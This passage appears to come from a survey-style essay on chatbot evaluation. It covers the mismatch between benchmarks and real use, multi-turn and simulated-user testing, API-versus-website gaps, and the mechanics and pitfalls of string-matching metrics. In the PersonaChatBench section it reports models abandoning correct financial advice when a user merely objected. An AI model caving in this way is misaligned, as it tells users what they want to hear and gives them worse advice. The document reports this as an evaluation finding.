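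Technical assistance was relevant to 65.1% of this use and reviewing work to 58.9%. Generating new material came to 25.5%, summarisation and information retrieval to 16.6% each, and data structuring, such as converting references to another citation style, to 4.0%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because one task can need several capabilities.) About 20 benchmarks from the release notes of seven AI developers covered only technical assistance, information retrieval and summarisation. A wider search turned up two for generation, but Miller and Tang found no widely adopted benchmark for reviewing work or data structuring.

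That overstates the gap for reviewing work. One of the tasks under that heading is modifying existing software to correct errors, which SWE-bench, already on the list, tests. The list does lack a test of reviewing someone's prose, such as checking the tone of an email. This would matter even more for ChatGPT, since its users often ask it to edit their own text.

However, they are too generous about summarisation. They recommend the MRCR benchmark, which measures whether a model can find particular passages planted in a long text. A model could do that perfectly and still write a poor summary of a memo.

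Categories this broad can hide gaps. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for finding them. A user types in a use case, and a language model writes a few example questions for it. The tool then searches about 70,000 questions from more than 20 benchmark suites for similar ones, and a second model call filters out the irrelevant results.

In a search for questions about writing a function in Python, an LLM judge rated 87% of the results as relevant. The share was 74% for C++, 35% for JavaScript and only 10% for Go. A chatbot's "coding" score may therefore reflect very little of its ability to write Go. The results for fiction were less uneven, with 76% for fantasy stories and 52% for historical fiction. These percentages are shares of the search results, so they don't show how many suitable questions exist in total.

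Ten specialists in language technology checked the tool on 71 other use cases, making 4,260 judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the relevance of its results for concrete applications at 0.74 on average, close to the LLM judge's 0.75. For use cases that already had a dedicated benchmark, they gave 0.58 and the judge gave 0.88. They did not check the comparisons between programming languages or between genres, which rest on the LLM judge alone. Errors of this size probably would not erase a gap as wide as the one between Python and Go, but they might erase the one between story genres.

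Questions on the right topic can also test the wrong thing. Diddee and colleagues ranked eight models on questions about Hinduism from two sources. Some of the models that did best on questions from a multiple-choice knowledge test ranked near the bottom on those from HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most plausible continuation of a text. A passage about how to study ancient Hinduism is on topic, but picking a sensible continuation takes little knowledge of the religion.

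*LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (Liu, Xie and Jiang, 2026) compares 6,070 climate questions that people asked chatbots with the 3,083 questions in ClimaQA, a benchmark that language models generated from textbooks. The users' questions came from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and a French climate service. A language model labelled every question by topic, what the user wanted and the form of answer it called for.

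The share of questions about atmospheric science and climate processes was 63 percentage points higher in the benchmark than among real users' questions. Real users asked much more about climate policy and the energy transition, which the benchmark barely covered. About 60% of the benchmark questions were fact lookups, compared with roughly 20% of the real ones. People more often wanted advice or help with writing, and they usually needed answers in paragraphs or lists, whereas the benchmark mostly called for a single value, a brief statement or a choice between options.

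ClimaQA was designed to test graduate-level science, so it contains little about policy. But even on atmospheric science, real users wanted different kinds of help and different forms of answer from those ClimaQA tests. Adding policy questions in the same format would therefore fix only part of the mismatch.

Bytedance Seed is unusual in starting from usage data. An appendix to the Seed1.8 card uses the distribution of ChatGPT use from Chatterji and colleagues, in which the top three uses are information seeking, text editing and tutoring. It then maps the common use cases to categories of benchmarks. The card includes other tests because they cover economically valuable work or because they require difficult reasoning, which is why there are many maths competitions. It reports each benchmark separately and doesn't combine the results into a score weighted by the ChatGPT usage shares.

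A benchmark assigned to a use case may not test that use. The card says it includes three writing benchmarks because people do so much writing with chatbots. Two of them, DeepConsult and DeepResearch Bench, are for research reports, and the third, DiscoX, is for translating long expert texts between Chinese and English. Translation appears in the ChatGPT data, but none of the three involves improving an email or a cover letter. The internal education test comes closer, as one example task is to correct a pupil's English essay and explain the corrections. The company also left out the results of its internal health tests, citing data privacy, so outsiders can't judge how well it covers that use.

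### Why easy scoring narrows coverage

Closed questions are very easy to mark, while a page of advice needs a person or an LLM judge. This difference influences which questions get into a test. Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" explains the skew in agent benchmarks better than employment or economic value does, because developers favour fields where tasks are easy to state and results are easy to verify. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching against a stored answer for at least part of the scoring, and 40.7% used nothing else. Only 17.1% used an LLM judge. LLM judges have become more common since 2024, so those shares have probably shifted.

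Starting from real questions doesn't prevent the problem. To build *LiveAgentBench*, a test for AI agents, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected questions that people had posted on sites such as Quora, Zhihu and TikTok. They dropped questions that a simple search could answer and kept those that required a tool, such as a browser, which left 1,112 cases. Most were open-ended, so annotators rewrote them until each had a short, unambiguous answer that would not change over time. The finished benchmark has 374 tasks, which a program marks by string matching.

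Treating the wifi question the same way might produce "Which channel is the router in this screenshot using?" The new question has a definite answer, and it still involves a home network and a picture that the agent has to read. But the original user wanted to know what to do, and the agent no longer has to choose sensible advice for a situation with missing details.

Li and colleagues checked that rewritten tasks stayed close to the originals. They listed the abilities and the environment that each version required, such as reasoning and a web browser, and rebuilt the task if more than half of the list failed to match. This standard is loose because it lets up to half of the requirements change. It also compares only what the agent needs for the task, so a request for advice can pass as equivalent to a request for a fact. Where a category had no suitable user questions, annotators made up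 tasks from their own experience.

Closed questions let anyone rerun the test and get the same marks, and they don't need a judge model, whose preferences might distort the result. To check the answers, Li and colleagues had two people solve each task independently and brought in a third when they disagreed. This check wouldn't work for questions with no single correct answer, such as how best to comfort a friend.

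A score based only on closed questions applies to a small part of what people ask. If closed questions make up 20% of requests, roughly the middle of the range estimated in the previous section, a chatbot that gets 90% of them right could be succeeding on anything from 18% to 98% of all requests. Adding more closed questions makes the 90% figure more precise but hardly narrows that range. To narrow it, an evaluator has to include open-ended requests and find some way of marking them.

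## What a fixed list of questions leaves out: follow-up turns and the product itself

A test can include the right mix of requests and still be unrealistic. Benchmark prompts usually contain everything the model needs, and many tests end after one reply. A real user might write "My wifi keeps dropping", mention two messages later that it only happens on a work laptop, and complain when the advice doesn't help. Users also type into a product, which adds hidden instructions to the conversation and may search the web or remember earlier chats. Evaluators often skip the product and call the model through the API.

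Spreading the same information across turns can lower a model's scores a lot. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete benchmark instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Models averaged 90% when they got the whole instruction at once and 65% when they got it in pieces. The drop appeared even in two-turn conversations, and in every model tested, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

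### The same questions, asked by people

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared how well models answer exam questions on their own with how well people answer them while chatting with a model. It used 396 multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, and tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. Each model answered every question 50 times on its own. The researchers also recruited 650 online workers, who each answered three questions unaided and nine while chatting with one of the models. The workers could write whatever they liked to the chatbot, and they earned ten cents for each correct answer.

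When the models answered on their own, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points on average. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. GPT-4o still came first, but a 5-point lead might change a company's decision about whether to pay for the larger model. The gap shrank partly because Llama made more mistakes and people caught some of them. Accuracy was higher with a person than without one on 44% of questions for Llama, but on only 15% for GPT-4o.

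Most of the errors people introduced came from how they asked. In over 300 conversations, the person submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o had answered correctly all 50 times when tested alone. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often after the person asked a slightly different question or left out part of the problem. Only 34% of all conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user asking the question almost word for word, getting an answer and submitting it.

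The participants had a complete question and four possible answers in front of them. Someone with a wifi problem has neither, so people may leave out even more in ordinary use. But they may try harder when the problem is their own. The study included only two models, so it can't show how a longer ranking would change.

### The same prompts, typed into the product

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chatbot's website. They used nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and ran each five times between March and May 2026. They entered each website prompt in a new chat in a fresh browser, within seconds of the matching API call.

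All seven systems scored lower on the website, by 3.4 percentage points on average, but some individual results changed much more. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points worse through the website on a benchmark that gives the model two versions of a personal dispute, one where the user is right and one where the user is wrong, and checks whether it sides with the user both times.

The order of the systems also changed. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, and between the API and website rankings it averaged 0.52. In two cases, a company's own models swapped places:

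| Benchmark | Model | API | Website |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8% | 90.8% |
| | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3% | 89.0% |

Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. The BBQ sample had 200 questions, so GPT 5.4's lead through the API amounts to fewer than three questions. The rank correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, where every system scored between about 92% and 96%, but it was 0.96 on a test of factual knowledge where scores ran from about 12% to 63%. API scores therefore seem good enough to tell strong systems from weak ones, but not to rank close competitors.

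The cause of the gap is unclear. The researchers added publicly circulating versions of the products' hidden instructions to their API calls, but the average size of the gap, in either direction, only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness and reasoning-effort settings didn't explain it either. The companies don't reveal exactly which model answers on the website, so the study may partly have compared different models.

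It is also weak evidence of how the product performs in normal use. Wang and colleagues switched off memory and tools where they could (they had to ask Gemini not to search the web), and every test was a single turn. With web search on, the website might well beat the API on factual questions.

### The same task, with different users

In *PersonaChatBench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and changed the user. Their benchmark has 806 tasks in health consultation, coding, maths tutoring, financial advice, customer service and travel planning. A language model plays the user, following a description that the tested chatbot never sees. For example, one simulated patient is in a hurry and volunteers little, while another is well informed and forthcoming. Except in maths, all simulated users given the same task continue from the same opening question and first reply.

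The researchers gave 20 models separate scores for doing the task and for meeting the needs the user expressed, such as a request for plain language. Averaged over the models, the gap in task scores between the types of user with the highest and lowest scores was about 9 points in customer service, 8 in coding, 7 in health, 3 in finance and under 2 in maths. They left travel out of this comparison. The gap could be much wider for a single model. For example, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7% of customer service conversations with self-doubting users and 72.0% with users who asked for reasons. That is one of the largest gaps among many comparisons, so it is not typical.

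The two scores rank the models differently. Claude Opus 5.5 came first on tasks and fifth on needs, GPT-6 Astra came third on tasks and first on needs, and GPT-6 Sol came 15th on tasks and second on needs. In 43.8% of the coding conversations that produced a working program, at least one of the user's needs was still partly or wholly unmet.

A model can also get a high needs score by giving in. In one finance task, the client objected to a recommendation without offering new facts, and GPT-6 Astra withdrew it. Its task score fell from 64.8 to 53.4, but it got full marks for meeting the client's needs. On the same question, the models withdrew 16 of the 17 answers that had at first matched the marking criteria.

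Longer conversations can raise a score too. In finance, some criteria counted if the chatbot covered them in any reply, so users who kept talking gave it more chances to meet them. Simulated users without a description stopped after the first reply in 60% of conversations, compared with 7% for simulated users with a description.

Each description combines several traits, so the results can't show which trait made the difference. They also don't show how common such users are. GPT-6 Luna did most of the automatic grading, and GPT models took the first four places on needs, which could be partly because the judge gives higher scores to models from its own family. In five of the six fields, automatic checks found that about 96% of the simulated users stuck to their description and the facts of the task, but a simulated user can do that without behaving like a real one.

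### Do simulated users behave like real ones?

Language models write longer messages than real people do when they play users. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), simulated maths students wrote up to 90 words per message, while real people wrote about 16. Describing a real person's style to the simulator shortened its messages to about 24 words. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar gap for search requests, with 37.5 words per message from the simulator and 12.8 from people.

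Simulated users can also make the chatbot's job easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer service tasks, using the same AI agent. The simulators tended to be more cooperative and to give more information up front. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

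The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with one Claude model playing the customer and 75.9% with another. A single simulated user can hide differences between groups of speakers. In the same study, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white American speakers of standard English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

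Simulated users may react to the wrong things. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, compared real and simulated replies in WildChat conversations where the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the user, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected to claims it judged false, including ones its own character had just made. Two Claude models came closer to the real difference between the two cases, but pushed back far too often overall. Another language model labelled the messages, so these percentages are approximate.

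But there is good evidence that simulated users can pass for real ones. For *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators saw pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and had to pick the real one. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. However, *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) points out that judging conversations one by one can miss patterns across many of them. For example, each simulated customer might be believable even if all of them are unusually patient.

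An evaluator mainly needs simulators to lead to the same conclusions about chatbots as real users would, and the results are encouraging when ratings are averaged. Dou and colleagues grouped their conversations by chatbot and type of task. Across these groups, ratings from simulated conversations had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for writing documents, at under 3% of the cost. But these simulators used profiles drawn from the real users' conversations, and an evaluator testing a new use may not have such conversations.

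In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 530 people to compare four models and had GPT-4o simulate each person in a parallel experiment. The simulated users ranked the four models in the same overall order as the people did, but they matched the individual person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

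Training a simulator on real conversations improves its predictions, but not always enough to justify the simulation. Chang and colleagues trained a simulator on some of their data and used it to predict how accurately people would answer new questions with each model's help. Training raised the correlation with the real results from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. For Llama, however, the model's accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.61 with those results.

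Simulated users therefore seem useful for broad comparisons between chatbots, but much less reliable for predicting a success rate or what one person will like. Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulators, having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

### Why stored answers fail after the first turn

A reference answer for a chatbot's second reply depends on what the first reply was. Suppose one chatbot answers the wifi question with a list of fixes, and the user says that restarting the router didn't help. Another chatbot asks which devices are affected, and the user says only the laptop is. A reference answer about router settings might suit the first conversation but would be poor advice in the second. If each exchange could go in just three directions, an evaluator would need 3 reference answers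 for the second reply, 9 for the third and 27 for the fourth.

Researchers faced this problem before modern chatbots existed. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studied systems that answered a series of questions about a text. The usual test took its questions from a recorded conversation between two people. Before each new question, it replaced the system's earlier answers with the recorded ones, so a mistake never affected the rest of the conversation.

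When the researchers kept the system's own answers instead of the recorded ones, 23% of the recorded questions no longer worked. In one conversation, the recorded answer to a question about a band's first song was "Punch in the Face", and the next question was "How did it fare?" The system had failed to name a song, so "it" referred to nothing.

The researchers also had people question four systems directly, and the ranking of two of them reversed. GraphFlow scored 64.9 to BERT's 63.2 on the recorded conversations, but people judged BERT's answers correct slightly more often, 82.6% against 81.0%. These systems only copied short passages from a text. A chatbot that writes several paragraphs gives the user many more things to respond to, so recorded follow-ups probably fit its answers even less often.

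One way around the problem is to check the final result instead of each reply. τ-bench, the customer service test that Zhou and colleagues used, compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct outcome. But of the conversations that failed this check, participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. It isn't clear which verdict is right, because this version of τ-bench has known errors in its tasks and scoring, and a customer can be satisfied with a refund that the company's rules forbid.

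## How string matching scores an answer

Exact match, word-overlap F1, BLEU and ROUGE-L became standard ways to compare the words of a response with those of a reference answer. Researchers designed them for short factual answers, translations and summaries, years before general-purpose chatbots existed.

One piece of advice for the wifi question shows how string matching works. Suppose the reference answer is "Restart the router, then wait two minutes before reconnecting." One chatbot writes a good paraphrase: "Turn the box off and on, give it a couple of minutes, and join the network again." Another nearly copies the reference but gets the waiting time wrong: "Restart the router, then wait two seconds before reconnecting." A router takes much longer than that to start, so the user may decide that restarting didn't help. The calculations below ignore capitals and punctuation. The reference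 has 9 words, the paraphrase 17 and the near-copy 9.

### Exact match and word-overlap F1

Exact match is all or nothing:

EM = 1 if the response and the reference are identical, and 0 otherwise

The score for a whole test is the percentage of responses that match. Both router responses get 0.

String matching suits questions with very short answers. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) used it to score a reading test of over 100,000 questions, where each answer is a piece of text from a Wikipedia article, such as a name or a date. Each test question has answers from several people, and a response only has to match one of them. Even so, when the researchers scored one person's answers against the others', only 77.0% matched. People mostly disagreed about how much to include. For example, one answer might be "monsoon trough" and another "movement of the monsoon trough".

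F1 gives partial credit in such cases. If the two texts share *o* words, the response has *n* words and the reference has *m*, then precision is the share of the response's words that are in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that are in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean:

*P* = *o*/*n*,  *R* = *o*/*m*,  F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) = 2*o*/(*m* + *n*)

The router paraphrase shares only "the" and "minutes" with the reference, so its F1 is 4/26, or 0.15. The near-copy shares 8 words, so its F1 is 16/18, or 0.89. Rajpurkar and colleagues also ignore "a", "an" and "the", which would lower the paraphrase's score to 0.09, because "the" is one of its two shared words.

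### BLEU

In 2002, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, wanted to let developers of translation systems check the effect of daily changes without waiting weeks for human judges. Their score uses n-grams, which are sequences of *n* consecutive words. For each length from one to four words, it takes the share of the response's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

*pₙ* = matching n-grams in the response / all n-grams in the response

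Clipping counts an n-gram as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. This lowers the one-word precision of the output "the the the the the the the" against the reference "The cat is on the mat" from 7/7 to 2/7.

Precision doesn't penalise a response for leaving things out, so BLEU also has a brevity penalty. If *c* is the length of the response and *r* the length of the reference, then

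*BP* = 1 if *c* > *r*, and exp(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise

BLEU = *BP* × ∜(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)

The fourth root makes this the geometric mean of the four precisions. The result lies between 0 and 1, though papers often multiply it by 100. Papineni and colleagues preferred a length penalty to recall because they allowed several references per sentence. If three translators wrote "always", "invariably" and "perpetually", a good translation should use one of these words, but using all three would give higher recall.

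In the near-copy, the wrong word stops one word, two pairs, three triples and three four-word sequences from matching the reference, so the precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 3/6. Their product is 0.19, the fourth root of that is 0.66, and the brevity penalty is 1 because the lengths are equal. The paraphrase has no two consecutive words in common with the reference, so *p*₂ is 0 and the whole score is 0, as low as an unrelated text could score.

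### ROUGE-L

Lin, in *ROUGE*, introduced a family of scores in 2004 for comparing automatic summaries with ones that people had written. Judging the summaries in a large research competition by hand would have taken more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If it has *L* words, then

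*R* = *L*/*m*,  *P* = *L*/*n*,  ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)*RP*/(*R* + β²*P*)

The number β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. With β = 1, the formula becomes 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), which is F1 with *L* in place of *o*. The shared words in both router responses are in the right order, so the scores are again 0.15 and 0.89.

ROUGE-L can never be higher than word-overlap F1, and it is lower when the order changes. In an example adapted from Lin, the reference is "police killed the gunman" and the answer is "the gunman killed police". The two contain the same words, so the answer's F1 is a perfect 1. Its ROUGE-L score is 0.5, which is better but still too high for a sentence with the opposite meaning.

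The router example shows both ways string matching goes wrong. A good answer gets a low score because its wording differs, and a bad answer gets a high score because only one word differs. In pass-or-fail marking, researchers call these errors a false negative and a false positive. The formulas don't connect "restart" with "turn off and on", a gap that embedding similarity is meant to close. They also treat "minutes" like any other word, even though the advice depends on it.

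### Length, formatting, word splitting and smoothing

Small changes that barely affect the advice can move these scores a lot:

| Response | Good advice? | F1 and ROUGE-L | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paraphrase | Yes | 0.15 | 0 |
| The near-copy with "seconds" | No | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| "Restart the router, then wait two minutes." | Yes | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| "1. Restart the router. 2. Wait two minutes. 3. Reconnect." | Yes | 0.63 | 0 |
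| The exact reference, followed by 27 words of other useful advice | Yes | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Leaving out "before reconnecting" lowers F1 slightly more than changing "minutes" to "seconds" does. The numbered list keeps most of the words, but it breaks up every four-word sequence, so its BLEU is 0. Adding 27 words reduces F1 from 1 to 0.40, even if all of them are helpful. If β is set very high, as it was in the summarisation competition, only recall counts, so the long response gets a perfect score whatever else it contains. This was less of a problem in the competition because the summaries had a target length, but chatbot answers can be any length.

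A program has to split text into words before it can count matches, and it can do this in several ways. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the same translations with different splitting rules and found differences of up to 1.8 points out of 100, more than many of the improvements papers reported. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both texts raised one English–Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4, because different rare words now matched each other. Using two references instead of one had a similar effect. Post released a program, SacreBLEU, that does its own splitting and prints the settings, so researchers can compare scores from different papers.

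A standard program doesn't help if its rules don't suit the text. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with written labels for signs, such as "HAMBURG1*". By default, SacreBLEU splits off the asterisks and counts them as words, and the output scores 25.61, compared with 10.18 when splitting is turned off.

Even the score of 10.18 depends on smoothing, which replaces a precision of zero with a small positive number. No three labels in a row matched, so the unsmoothed score would have been 0. SacreBLEU's default method counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth, which gives the router paraphrase a BLEU of 0.03. Another common method adds one to both the match count and the total count for sequences of two or more words, which gives 0.07. With either method, the paraphrase scores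 far below the near-copy.

Papineni and colleagues needed smoothing less because they added up the n-gram counts over the whole test before dividing. If the paraphrase and the near-copy were the only two responses in a test, adding up their counts would give a BLEU of 0.23, while averaging their separate scores would give 0.33. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020) found both approaches in research on programs that write comments for code. In one example from the paper, a change in word splitting moved the score by more than 15 points under one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another.

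### Why translations and short answers suit the method better

A translator has to convey what the source text says. Suppose the router advice is a translation from German. A second translator might write "Reboot the router and wait two minutes before you reconnect", which has an F1 of 0.63 and a BLEU of 0.31. The wording differs, but both translations have to mention the router and the two minutes because the source does. As Celikyilmaz and colleagues explain, people who judge the adequacy of a translation check how much of the original meaning it keeps. Someone who answers the wifi question has no source text to follow, so "Check whether other devices drop too" is a sensible reply even though it shares no words with the reference.

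A factual question limits the answer even more, often to a single name or number. Summaries fall between translation and advice, since the document supplies the content but the writer decides which parts matter.

Averaging scores over many sentences also helps. Papineni and colleagues expected BLEU to misjudge some sentences. For example, a translation that uses "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference uses "economy of East Asia". But they expected such errors to affect all systems about equally and to cancel out over a large test.

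Data in the BLEU paper show how much averaging can matter. Three translation programs and two human translators were scored on 500 sentences, divided into 20 blocks of 25. The two closest programs differed by about 0.009 in BLEU score. The reported test statistic suggests that this difference typically varied by about 0.012 from block to block, so a single block would have put the two programs in the wrong order roughly one time in five. Over all 20 blocks, the standard error of the difference was less than 0.003, and BLEU ranked the five in the same order as the human judges.

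Averaging scores over many questions removes only the errors that affect all systems alike. If one chatbot tends to use numbered lists, while another chatbot and the references use plain sentences, the first chatbot loses points on nearly every question. A larger test would only make that unfair result look more certain.

### Short answers still need normalising

Even a single number can have several correct forms. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about the world's population in 2000, where the reference gives both "6.1 billion" and "6,100,000,000". If the reference had only one of these, exact match would reject the other. Deleting punctuation would turn "6.1 billion" into "61 billion", which would match an answer ten times too large. The program has to convert both texts to numbers before it compares them.

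Normalisation includes converting different forms of an answer to a common one. The main matching program in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) handles many such differences, such as thousands separators, fractions, units and ordinals, before it compares two answers. It also accepts numbers that differ by at most a millionth. A second program in the same study allows a difference of 2%, which would accept 6.2 billion in place of 6.1 billion, or 1970 in place of 2000 if it were applied to dates.

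In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote correct maths answers without changing their meaning and tested whether four checking programs still accepted them. The programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. For the default version of one widely used checker, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop at the end. Another checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it correctly rejected 1,001 when the answer was 1,000 but wrongly accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

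Xin's rewrites are not typical responses, so these figures don't show how often the checkers fail in practice. However, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites an audit that found 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by such a checker were correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that rule-based checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. *PoTRE* (2026) lists typical cases, such as rejecting "7/5" when the reference is "1.4", or "Option I" when it is "I".

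Chatbots add another difficulty because they tend to answer in sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues gave InstructGPT 301 factual questions (*Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, 2023). Its accuracy was 12.6% by exact match, but people judged 71.4% of its answers correct. If the reference was "1995", for example, a full sentence saying that Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995 counted as wrong.

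When the researchers put 64 example questions with short answers in the prompt, exact match rose to 33.9%, while accuracy by human judgement rose only to 75.8%, so most of the apparent improvement was in the format of the answers. This version of InstructGPT still scored below all ten specialised question-answering systems in the study by exact match, but above them all by human judgement.

An evaluator can try to extract the short answer from a longer response before comparing it with the reference answer, but the score depends on the extraction rule. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three rules to the same responses to 1,319 school maths problems. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.37%. Accepting only a number after a special marker gave 87.87%, and searching for certain phrases or an equals sign gave 54.59%.

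## Why a long answer has no single correct text

Short answers vary mostly in format, so a program can often convert them to a common form before comparing them. Long answers also vary in ways that no conversion can remove. Two good answers to the wifi question may give the same advice in different words, give different advice, or suit readers who want different things. A metric that handles different wording well can still fail when the advice or the readers differ.

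### Many wordings for the same content

Suppose a good answer has ten sentences, and each sentence has three equally good wordings. If the wordings can be combined freely, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 good texts with the same content. On average, two writers who picked wordings at random would match on a third of the sentences but produce the same full text only once in 59,049 attempts.

The true number of good texts could be lower, because neighbouring sentences constrain each other. For example, a sentence that starts with "it" needs something to refer to, so some combinations won't work. The number could also be higher, because most sentences have far more than three good versions. With ten versions of each of the ten sentences, there would be ten billion possible texts.

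A program that recognises when two sentences mean the same thing would need to store only one version of each sentence, instead of every acceptable wording. A better metric could therefore solve the problem of different wording, at least in principle.

### Many choices of content

Suppose there are 20 equally good tips for fixing wifi, and every good answer gives five of them. There are 15,504 ways to choose five tips from 20, and each set can be listed in 120 orders.

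If there are 20 good tips, and a response and the reference answer each give 5 of them picked at random, the two will share 1.25 tips on average (5 × 5/20). Even a program that recognised every paraphrase and ignored the order would therefore give a good response an average score of only 25%. About 19% of good responses would share no tips with the reference answer and score 0.

This calculation assumes that writers choose tips at random and independently, but some tips are more obvious than others. If every good answer mentions restarting the router and takes its other four tips at random from the remaining 19, two answers share about 1.8 tips on average (1 + 16/19), and the average score rises to 37%. A longer list of possible tips would lower it.

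The low average matters because bad answers do not reliably score even lower. Under the original assumptions, a response with five good tips matches 1.25 tips on average, while one with three good tips and two useless ones that no reference contains matches 0.75. But on a single question, the better response scores higher only half the time. The two tie 32% of the time, and the worse one scores higher 18% of the time.

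Over 100 questions, most of this luck cancels out. The chatbot that gives five good tips would almost certainly score higher, unless the references were consistently closer to the other chatbot's kind of advice.

Good answers vary more on some tasks than on others. Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) compared texts that people had written for the same input in *What Comes Next?*. Translations of the same sentence were fairly similar in words and meaning, and so were simplified versions of the same sentence. Stories written from the same prompt varied much more in words and meaning, though not in grammar. Replies to the same conversation varied the most on every measure, and many pairs had no words in common. That variation may be exaggerated, because one person often wrote several replies to the same conversation and could have made them different on purpose.

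### What more references can and cannot fix

An evaluator can collect several reference answers for each question. In the wifi example, a tip has a 3 in 4 chance of being absent from any one reference, so the chance that it appears in at least one of *N* references is

1 − (3/4)ᴺ

With five references, this comes to about 76%, and it takes eleven to pass 95%.

The 76% applies only if the evaluator pools the tips from all five references. Many metrics instead compare the response with each reference separately and keep the highest score. The best match among the five references then shares about 2.2 tips with the response on average, or 45%. Pooling credits more of the good tips, but it makes omissions harder to detect because the pooled list would contain about 15 tips, and no good answer in this example gives more than five.

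*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives a real example in which a caller tells an emergency operator about a break-in, and the stored reply is "When was this break-in?" The operator could just as well ask whether anyone is hurt or say that help is on its way. Researchers call having many good replies to the same message the one-to-many problem.

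To see how much additional references help, researchers paid workers to write four extra replies at each of 6,740 points in 1,000 conversations. They then had people rate replies from four dialogue systems and a human at 100 of these points. BLEU-2, a version of BLEU that stops at two-word sequences, had a Pearson correlation with the human ratings of 0.18 with one reference and 0.29 with five. ROUGE-L's correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.28.

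Using more references also corrected the ranking of the human replies against the systems. With only one reference, three of the four systems had a higher BLEU-2 score than the human replies on the full test set. With several references, the human replies scored 0.164 and the best system scored 0.106.

The correlations stopped improving at roughly four to eight references, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that this many cover the possible replies well enough. But a correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ratings, so the plateau may reflect the limits of the metrics rather than good coverage. The replies were also short and conversational, and a page of advice could vary much more. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) argues that metrics like BLEU break down for stories, blogs and dialogue even with multiple references.

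The choice of reference matters even for summaries. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, scored human summaries of the same document against each other. In three collections, the average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 out of 100, although evaluators normally treat these summaries as correct.

They also tested whether changing the references would change a ranking of summarisation systems. For each document they picked one human summary at random as the reference, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. With BLEU and ROUGE, the rankings agreed only weakly to moderately in two collections. They were much more stable in the third, where summaries had at most 75 characters. In a collection of news articles, the version of ROUGE that keeps the best match needed five to ten references to give rankings as stable as BERTScore gave with one. (A stable ranking can still be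 wrong, of course.)

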